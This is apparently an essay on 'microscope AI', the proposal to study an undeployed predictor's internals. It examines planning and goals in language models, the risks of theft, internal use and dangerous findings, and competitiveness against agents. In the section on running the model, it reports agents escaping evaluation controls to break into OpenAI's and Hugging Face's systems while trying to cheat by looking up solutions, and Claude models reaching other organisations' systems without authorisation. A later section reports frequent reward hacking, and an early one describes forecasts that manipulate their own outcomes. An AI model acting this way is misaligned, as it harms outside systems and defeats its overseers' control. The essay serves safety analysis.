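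### Byrnes's criterion

Steven Byrnes proposes a more useful criterion, that the model shouldn't consider the consequences of its own outputs. A model that predicts chess moves can plan on White's behalf without choosing its predictions for their effect on the reader. A model that doesn't choose its outputs for their effects can't manipulate or deceive anyone on purpose. A robot vacuum cleaner can't meet the criterion, because it has to choose its movements for their effects.

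Hubinger proposes what he calls myopia for the same purpose. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how well the output matches the data, regardless of the output's consequences. He suggests inspectors may find it easier to verify myopia than to detect deception directly.

Ordinary training on text gives a model no reason to consider consequences. The loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

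where xₜ is the next word and p is the probability the model gave it. The text already exists, so no prediction can change it, and influencing the world can't lower the loss. This stops being true if the predictions affect what happens next. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of a run on its deposits. An honest forecast has an average loss of 0.69. If a public forecast of 99% causes so much panic that a run really does become 99% likely, the loss falls to 0.06. Training on many such cases would favour forecasts that make themselves come true, even though nobody meant to reward manipulation.

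Developers of a microscope can avoid this by training on data they collected beforehand and keeping the predictions private. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that a language model's outputs and their consequences can form a loop between the model and its environment. A chatbot that talks to people and runs code is in such a loop, unlike a microscope that nobody talks to.

A model might still consider consequences even if training doesn't reward it for doing so. To predict people, it has to represent how they weigh the effects of what they say, and nothing in the loss prevents it from applying the same reasoning to its own outputs. Byrnes thought that training on prediction seemed very safe, but he considered it an open question whether a safe training procedure exists. He proposed that people build the interface separately instead of training the model to produce outputs for them,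 and he thought interpretability tools were about as good an interface as any. This removes one source of pressure to influence readers, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what the model has already learned.

### Planning inside language models

Training on prediction alone seems to produce some planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that a base model, trained only to predict text, already planned, and that later training to follow instructions improved this planning.

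These studies use a modest definition of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a model plans if it represents a future word, and this representation causes it both to produce the word later and to prepare for it. For example, given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to say "accountant" needs to say "an" first. Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, usually got this right, and suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Smaller models often said "a", but boosting their weaker planning features helped them say "an".

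Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. The larger Qwen-3 models often represented the rhyme at the end of the first line, but they seldom shaped the second line to prepare for it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) also found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that models retain information about correct continuations they don't use.

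Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models plan only a short way ahead because ordinary training does little to penalise poor planning. A model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the next word. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage more planning. This favours microscope AI, which needs no reinforcement learning. But planning increased with model size in these experiments, and the largest models of late 2026 probably have far more than 14 billion parameters.

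Researchers using current tools can mistake stored information for a plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on couplets and found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the activations at the break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line, so the information at the break had hardly any effect.

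Tools can also miss an important mechanism. When Ma and Rui replaced the output of one attention head at a time in Gemma, they saw no effect. Replacing five heads together, in a test that isolated the rhyme information they carried, recovered about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. Ma and Rui also knew what they were looking for, because a couplet has to rhyme. A hidden goal may never produce a single telltale word, and Hanna and Ameisen say researchers would first have to identify a direction in the activations that corresponds to the suspicious behaviour.

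Goals are harder to identify than plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it steered through small mazes. Probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the goal, and some of the moves the model was about to make. One set of mazes contained a key that had no use. The model picked it up in 17% of the runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. The model may have learned to value keys, or it may just have wrongly expected to need one. It was also acting as an agent, so the experiment is more useful for learning how to look for goals than for learning whether prediction creates them.

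A goal inside a model may belong to somebody it is modelling. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes an AI assistant as a character that a language model simulates, and discusses whether the underlying model also has goals. One view is that it has none and works like an operating system that runs the characters. The opposite view is that it is like a shoggoth, a fictional monster, wearing the assistant as a mask while it pursues alien goals. An intermediate view is that the model has only a limited role in choosing which character to play.

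Anthropic leaves the question open for models with further training, but notes that people usually think of purely predictive models as having no agency of their own. If that is right, it would help microscope AI. But people inspecting such a model could still find a plan to deceive somebody and have to decide whether it belongs to the model or to a character in a story. Arghal and colleagues point out that no established method reliably attributes goals to AI agents, let alone distinguishes a model's goals from those of its characters.

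## What other risks remain if a powerful model is never deployed?

Even a model with no goals of its own can lead to harm. People have to run it to study it, somebody could steal it, and what people learn from it may be dangerous. Microscope AI removes some of these risks but barely reduces others.

### Running the model

Inspecting a network means running it many times. Running a pure predictor has no effect on the outside world. If the model gives rain a probability of 70%, for example, a program only stores the number 0.7.

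Companies also test models as agents, with tools for running code and plenty of time to work on a task. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal evaluations of hacking skills, the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was that the agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions. They also rarely gave up. Of the test problems they discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

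One research model was behind most of this activity. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release that model, but withholding it from the public did not protect Hugging Face. Agents had also reached the internet without permission before the evaluations, during training in May. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

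Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that AI agents are dangerous because they combine intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to affect the world). OpenAI's agents had all three. A microscope model has intelligence but no tools, and if training went as planned, it has no goals. Microscope AI therefore nearly removes this risk, as long as nobody connects the model's outputs to anything.

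It is hard to avoid deploying a powerful model in any form. Its owner will want to know what it could do in the wrong hands, and the obvious way to find out is to train a copy as an agent and test it, which recreates the danger. AI agents that help inspect the model also need tools, even if the model itself has none.

### Use inside the company

A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. Under that broad definition, even a microscope model is deployed, because researchers have access to it. For microscope AI, the important question is whether anyone uses the model's outputs or actions to do work.

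OpenAI had GPT-4 for internal use for six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep some future models in-house permanently. The main attraction is automating the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. A company might gain more by using a model to speed up its own research than by selling access to it, and it would keep competitors from using its best model.

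Internal models may also have weaker safeguards than public ones, because safeguards often make a model less capable and a company risks less harm to its reputation when only its own staff use the model. They may have wider permissions too, perhaps including permission to change the code that trains their successors. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is speculation, since companies publish little about internal use. The later Hugging Face incident is one example of weaker safeguards, since OpenAI was running its research model with safeguards reduced.

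A company can withhold a model from the public and still deploy it internally, as Anthropic's recent commitments show. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has stopped the general release of new frontier models while its safety and security measures catch up. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the pause in an essay that also set a separate, much shorter restriction on the company's own use of new models. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. After that, the company may use the model for this research even if the public still can't use it.

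Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026) quotes both proposals in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers the voluntary wait hopelessly short. He calculates that even if six more generations of models came before people lost control, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

Microscope AI would make the waiting period permanent and extend it to every kind of work. A company that kept to this would remove the risks of internal use. But outsiders can't see when a company's staff start relying on a model, as they can when the company releases one. The policy could also erode gradually. For instance, an engineer might use the model's predictions to filter training data for another system without thinking of this as deployment.

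Stix and colleagues recommend strict rules about who may use an internal model and for what, with a dedicated team and a board to oversee them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. At a company using microscope AI, these evaluators could check which programs and people receive the model's outputs, which is much easier than judging whether an agent with thousands of legitimate tasks is behaving safely.

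### Theft and retraining

A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Stix and colleagues mention foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors as possible thieves, and warn that employees could misuse their access. Any of them could use the model even if its owner had decided never to deploy it.

A thief could also turn a predictor into an agent. Most of today's chatbots and coding agents start out as text predictors, which developers then train further, often by rewarding them for completing tasks, and connect to tools. A thief could do the same without paying for the training that gave the model its knowledge. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system built around a predictor that is indifferent to the consequences of its answers. It warns that training the predictor on its own interactions and their results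 would bring back the pressure to steer events that the design tries to exclude. The safety of a microscope model likewise depends on how people later train and use it, so a stolen copy won't necessarily be safe.

A thief might not need to train the model further to turn it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict human text learns to imitate people, who have goals. A simple program that repeatedly asks such a model what a person would do next, and then does it, is a crude agent. A model trained only on protein sequences would be far harder to turn into an agent, though it might still help someone do harmful biology.

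Microscope AI makes theft less likely in some ways. A public service runs on many machines, and strangers can train imitations on its answers. A microscope model could stay on a few isolated machines with no outside users. However, its inspectors need much deeper access than ordinary users because they have to record and change activations. The earlier estimate was that checking a large model's important connections would take 340 working years, so finishing in one year would mean giving 340 people this access. The owner could give them an interface that lets them run experiments but doesn't let them copy the weights.

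After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. A company that keeps a model as a microscope couldn't do the same, because its researchers need to run and study the model. In the same incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. A company that keeps a microscope model and also develops agents therefore has to protect the model from its own agents as well as from people.

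Microscope AI can reduce the chance of theft, but a stolen model would be about as harmful as any other stolen model with the same knowledge.

### Knowledge that is dangerous in itself

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in it while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected. But they have brought forward their own move to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

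Anthropic had been more open about earlier findings. In July, its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a signature scheme called HAWK and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system then in use, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now.

Researchers probably learned of these weaknesses from the models' outputs, not by inspecting their internals. But a method for breaking a cipher is equally dangerous however people learn it, and they will still know it after a company switches off the model.

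Microscope AI leaves this risk in place and could make it worse, because its purpose is to give people usable knowledge. Developers can train an assistant to refuse dangerous questions, though determined users often get around this. A written explanation has no such barrier. It may also be only a page long, and so much easier to leak than a huge file of weights. Inspectors can't always tell that a circuit contains something dangerous until they have understood it.

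Microscope AI lets a model's owner review each discovery before it spreads. With a released model, a stranger may be the first to find a weakness, and the developer may never hear about it. The owner could also leave dangerous subjects out of the training data. That would probably work better for biology, where much of the danger depends on particular experimental results, than for cryptography, where a weakness follows from mathematics that the model could learn from other data.

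Secrecy may give only temporary protection. Two companies made such discoveries separately, so other developers probably can too. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. The statement also argues that early discovery gives defenders time to act. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses if defenders can replace the affected systems before somebody else finds the method. Early discovery would help much less with a weakness that has no practical remedy.

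Knowledge can also do harm when it is kept secret. Stix and colleagues warn that a company with exclusive use of very advanced AI could accumulate enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed. Their warning is about AI workers, but a company could gain some of the same power just by studying a superhuman model of financial markets or public opinion that nobody else understood. Publishing everything would prevent that but would also release dangerous findings, so somebody would have to decide case by case what to publish.

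### Speeding up AI development

People who understand how a model works may be able to build a stronger one. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* discusses this risk. Olah agreed that interpretability probably speeds up progress and that this is partly bad, but he was willing to bet that the benefits are greater.

Olah thought the effect of interpretability research depended mainly on whether researchers who understand their models can design better ones than an automated search through many possible designs. If they can, progress would speed up, but the field would also move towards deliberate design, which he expected to help considerably with alignment. If they can't, interpretability would bring neither the acceleration nor that benefit, but it would still be useful for auditing.

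Recent work on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task properly, illustrates how closely the two effects are linked. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models cheated in 50 to 96% of runs on three common benchmarks. The researchers found that simple probes can detect a signal inside the models that accompanies cheating. Developers could use the probes to find and fix training tasks that encourage cheating. This would make agents more honest, and probably more capable too, since they would learn to do the tasks.

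Olah's argument assumes that the people who gain speed also gain understanding, but a competitor could copy an improved design from a paper without studying why it works. The argument also leaves out what people might learn from a microscope about subjects other than its own network. A model trained on the records of thousands of AI experiments could reveal what makes training succeed, and its owner could use that knowledge to build stronger agents. Leaving such records out of the training data would reduce this risk.

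Microscope AI does little to reduce the risk of accelerating the field, because building the model could itself have that effect. Amodei says that a leading company has more influence over other companies' safety practices, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The owner of the strongest predictor would face the same tension, because its success would show competitors what is possible even if it never released anything.

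### The temptation to use the model

The owner of a microscope model could turn it into an agent as easily as a thief could, and would have strong reasons to do so, including the economic pressure covered in the next section. Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that his company, Anthropic, put off its next training run by at least six weeks, shortly after raising $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. A company can evidently give up some speed under such pressure, but a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than never deploying the model.

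Fear of rivals can also push an owner to deploy the model. Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. An owner who believed that a hostile government was about to deploy an agent could use the same reasoning to justify deploying a microscope model. Bengio and colleagues add that some people might deploy dangerous agents deliberately, for profit or out of malice, and the model's owner or managers may change.

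A policy of never deploying a model has to survive every such moment. With a 95% chance of lasting through each year, it would have only about a 60% chance of lasting ten. The owner could improve those odds by sharing control with other organisations, so that nobody could run the model for a new purpose without their consent. The owner could also delete the model after people had learned what they could from it, which would end the risk of theft too. But then nobody could check the explanations against the model or study it again with better tools, and any knowledge not yet extracted would be lost.

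## Can human insight compete with AI that acts?

A company that uses its best model only as a microscope gives up whatever the model could have earned or achieved by acting. If the sacrifice is too large, nobody will make it, and microscope AI won't reduce any risk, however safe it is. Hubinger makes a similar point about doing nothing, which is quite safe but doesn't help with the AI that other people build. He therefore judges each proposal on both competitiveness and safety.

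### Hubinger's two tests

A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing its entire lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished product would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

Microscope AI does fairly well on training because the model only has to predict. In 2020 Hubinger took the success of GPT-2 as a sign that developers could train powerful predictors competitively, and the chatbots and coding agents built on such predictors have since confirmed this. But the training test also covers the effort of extracting the knowledge, which Hubinger left open because it depends on the interpretability tools. The earlier estimate of 340 working years to check one mid-sized model's important connections suggests that extraction could easily take longer than training.

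He worried more about performance, because a person who has learned everything a model knows still has to do the work. Microscope AI is unlikely to help with jobs that need fine motor control, or with large numbers of small decisions that would cost too much to pay people to make. For example, a bank that screens thousands of card payments a minute can't have an expert check each one, however well informed the expert is.

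Hubinger's best case for microscope AI is a world where advanced AI is valuable mainly for a few big decisions, such as those made by a chief executive or the head of an AI research programme. The cost of a human decision-maker is then small compared with the stakes, and better understanding may be all that person needs. Customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker, perhaps because people find it easier to negotiate with one another. People could also use what they learned from the model to safely build other systems for the jobs that microscope AI can't do.

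Olah hopes that a leading coalition might use only microscope AI for a time. The coalition would need a large lead over its competitors, and the size of that lead depends on how much relying on human understanding slows its work.

### The human bottleneck

Suppose a share f of a project needs human understanding, and AI makes the rest s times faster. The overall speed-up is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s),

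a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If f is 0.1 and s is 100, the speed-up is 1 / 0.109, or about 9.2. A project that would have taken 100 months takes 10.9, of which people spend 10 on understanding. Even if the rest took no time at all, the project would still take those 10 months, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

A rival whose agents do everything 100 times faster finishes the same project in one month. A coalition that insists on human understanding would therefore need a head start of about ten months to finish first, and another for the next project.

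The formula overestimates microscope AI's speed-up by assuming that the remaining 90% of the work becomes a hundred times faster. Under the strict proposal, the powerful model does none of that work, so the gain would have to come from ordinary software, weaker AI, or the new knowledge itself. The formula also assumes that people always understand things at the same speed, which underestimates the speed-up. More people could share the reading, or AI systems could help with it, though using AI brings back some of the danger. If understanding became five times faster, the overall speed-up would rise from 9.2 to about 34.

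The formula also ignores delays that affect everyone. Suppose 30% of a drug project consists of waiting for trials that nobody can hurry, 10% needs human understanding, and AI makes the other 60% a hundred times faster. The whole project then runs about 2.5 times faster. A rival that skips the human understanding but still waits for the trials runs about 3.3 times faster, so it beats the first project by only a third. Requiring human insight slows work relatively little in medicine, where experiments are slow, and a great deal in software or mathematics.

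AI research is probably the worst case for someone using microscope AI, because each result can speed up the search for the next. A rival that is 11 times faster on the first project may have an even larger lead on the second.

Finally, speed isn't the only thing that matters. People who understand a subject may avoid dead ends that agents would explore quickly, and may choose better projects.

### What agents achieved in 2026

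*Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. That is 880,000 hours of work, or 440 working years if an agent's hour counts the same as a person's. People could benefit without looking inside a model because the agents produced a proof that a computer could check.

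Agents are also very good at the calculations that fill much of a physicist's time. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have solved nearly 90% of them. When the researchers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, its response was that the mistakes were in those solutions. The experts checked and agreed, which raised its score to 49 out of 50. The average cost was under $3 per problem.

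Kagan-Kans also mentions a physicist whose doctoral thesis took a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Claude Opus 5.5 recreated the core of it in 10 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that is 200 times faster. But if 10% of a project needs human understanding, doing the rest 200 times faster instead of 100 raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.6 times. As agents improve, their owners therefore give up more by waiting for people to understand.

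The physics results also give little reason to think that one company has the margin Olah had in mind. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46 of the 50 problems.

Hubinger's hopes for microscope AI, however, rested on high-level judgement rather than calculation, and he named AI research as an example. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of that judgement with eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model or person decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. The 24 human experts, at least two per problem, had no AI help with these decisions. The study measured how much computing time each model or person needed to reach a given score.

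Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. An expert who had learned from a microscope AI might do better than these experts did, but would have to become more than twice as efficient to match Claude Opus 5.5, and the efficiency of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

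There are good reasons to be cautious about this. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results, and they gave everyone the problem instead of asking them to find one worth solving. The models' final scores, as opposed to their efficiency, have been doubling only about every 15 months.

Agents do much worse when they have to carry out a whole research project. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks built from physicists' own projects, which had taken an average of about 270 days. An agent received a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start, and had to survey the literature, plan and do the research, and write a paper. No system passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts (27%). The researchers studied attempts by GPT-6 Astra and found that its main weaknesses were a lack of rigour and expert intuition, not gaps in its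 knowledge of physics.

Chandra and colleagues describe a similar weakness from their own experience. Agents asked to suggest new problems tend to dwell on details that a physicist would find uninteresting, and they aren't good at replacing an overly hard problem with a simpler, equally interesting one. As of October 2026, autonomous agents had produced no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

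People therefore still have an advantage in some of the judgements that matter most. This helps microscope AI less than it seems to, because if a model has no sense of which problems are worth working on, physicists can't acquire one by studying its internals. They would gain more from a model that knows something important but can't use it, and these benchmarks don't test for such knowledge.

### Why look inside a model that can answer?

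Olah's example of Google Translate is somewhat less persuasive now than in 2019, when a system that translated well couldn't explain the grammar it had learned. A student can now ask a chatbot for a translation, the rule behind it, and ten exercises. This raises the question of what inspecting a model adds when people can simply ask it.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that it adds very little. Segerie, an AI safety researcher, criticised many of the reasons people give for doing interpretability research, and microscope AI was one of them. He made three main points:

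- Almost every economic incentive favours agents.
- Interpretability had been mostly useless for discovering facts about the world. Researchers who looked inside AlphaZero had searched for concepts that people already knew, while Go players learned by watching what programs did. He doubted that anyone could learn category theory, a branch of mathematics, by reverse-engineering the brain of the mathematician Terence Tao.
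- New knowledge usually takes agency. If a fact is already written down, a search engine can find it. If the data don't contain it, somebody has to experiment or think actively. A predictor might still pick up a fact that is implicit in the data, but even legendary mathematicians don't make discoveries just by reading textbooks. Segerie suspected that a model able to do so would be beyond the level of Ramanujan, the largely self-taught mathematical genius, and too dangerous to build.

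Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed in a comment on Segerie's post, arguing that this was the wrong way to reason about new science because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to foresee. Segerie answered that the same defence would work for any research direction, so people still have to weigh the specific arguments for each one. That seems right, though Ngo's argument is still a good reason to fund some interpretability research. A company deciding whether to give up agents needs more than the possibility of an unexpected breakthrough.

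A Stanford blog post, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the related view that engineering needs results more than understanding. It calls this a "wait and see" position and suggests that people who hold it should hope somebody else is doing the analysis. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, concedes more to the critics. It describes growing concern that much interpretability research has had no practical impact, and proposes judging the research by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside the field. Microscope AI has to meet that standard because its purpose is to guide decisions.

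The evidence has since weakened Segerie's second point. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans probably learned something from them, although they saw only moves, not activations. Segerie later praised that study but expected general-purpose AI to make such work obsolete because it would be able to teach people the concepts directly. The knot theorem, which came out two years before his post, is also a partial counterexample if saliency counts as inspection.

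His third point is strong for a model trained on text and much weaker for one trained on measurements. A genome model doesn't need to be anything like Ramanujan to pick up patterns in DNA that nobody has written down. It also doesn't need the agency to run experiments if its training data include the results of experiments that scientists have already run.

Whether asking a model is enough depends largely on whether people can check its answer. Andreas Karch, a physicist who supplied one of the faulty solutions for *TheoPhysEval*, told Kagan-Kans that he now gives GPT-6 Astra one of his old papers a day to look for mistakes, and that it nearly always has a comment. Karch can check each comment by redoing the calculation, so it hardly matters how the model found the problem. But nobody can check a forecast of the next financial crisis until it is too late to use it, so evidence about how the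 model reached the forecast is much more valuable.

### Where inspection could win

Some decisions require reasons, such as a central bank's interest rate decisions, which it typically makes about eight times a year and has to defend in public. This is close to Hubinger's best case of a few decisions with high stakes. If rising wages were the stated reason for a model's forecast, inspectors could test whether the forecast really depends on wages, but not whether the economy itself depends on them.

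Inspection could also pay off when people use the same knowledge many times. At $200,000 each, 340 working years of inspection would cost $68 million, enough to buy about 23 million answers from an agent at $3 a question. A law of nature that engineers use every day would easily repay that cost, while a fact that matters to one company probably wouldn't. However, an agent that discovers a law can also write it down for people to reuse just as cheaply, so reuse is a reason to prefer inspection only when asking an agent doesn't produce the law.

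That is most likely with models that don't output language. A genome model outputs probabilities for DNA sequences, and a weather model outputs temperatures and winds, so researchers have to study a model's internals or behaviour to find out what it has learned. Goodfire says its work on scientific models promises new scientific insights, and its Alzheimer's finding came from a model of this kind. Microscope AI's main competitor here is an agent that analyses the original data. A good test of the Alzheimer's work would be to give an agent data from the same blood samples, without the genome model, and see whether it also singled out the length of DNA fragments.

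Little is lost by leaving such a model undeployed, because few people want a genome model to act as an agent. The safety benefit is also smaller, since these aren't the models people most fear as agents. Inspection is therefore most competitive with deployment where microscope AI is least needed as a safety measure.

Microscope AI becomes more practical if developers accept delay. The ten-month handicap in the earlier example is about seven times as long as Anthropic's six-week training delay, and it would recur with every project. A company is unlikely to accept that alone, but the handicap would matter much less if its rivals had it too. If a law or treaty barred the most powerful models from acting anywhere, a microscope would only have to be worth more than its cost, even if agents could outperform it.

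### Inspection alongside deployment

Companies are paying for interpretability to help them deploy agents. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced in February 2026 that the company had raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation to let people understand and edit what is inside the "black box". Later that year, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff were investigating how its AI had caused the summer's security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

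In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, as the four outside groups that would assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models on site. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but points out that they will have less access than employees, although Altman had pledged the same access.

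This is much closer to auditing than to microscope AI. It easily passes Hubinger's performance test, because the company keeps its agents and hopes to make them more reliable. It could still help microscope AI indirectly by funding tools and training people that microscope AI would need, though tools built for auditing may not suit discovery. Better audits also make it easier for a company to justify deploying the model.
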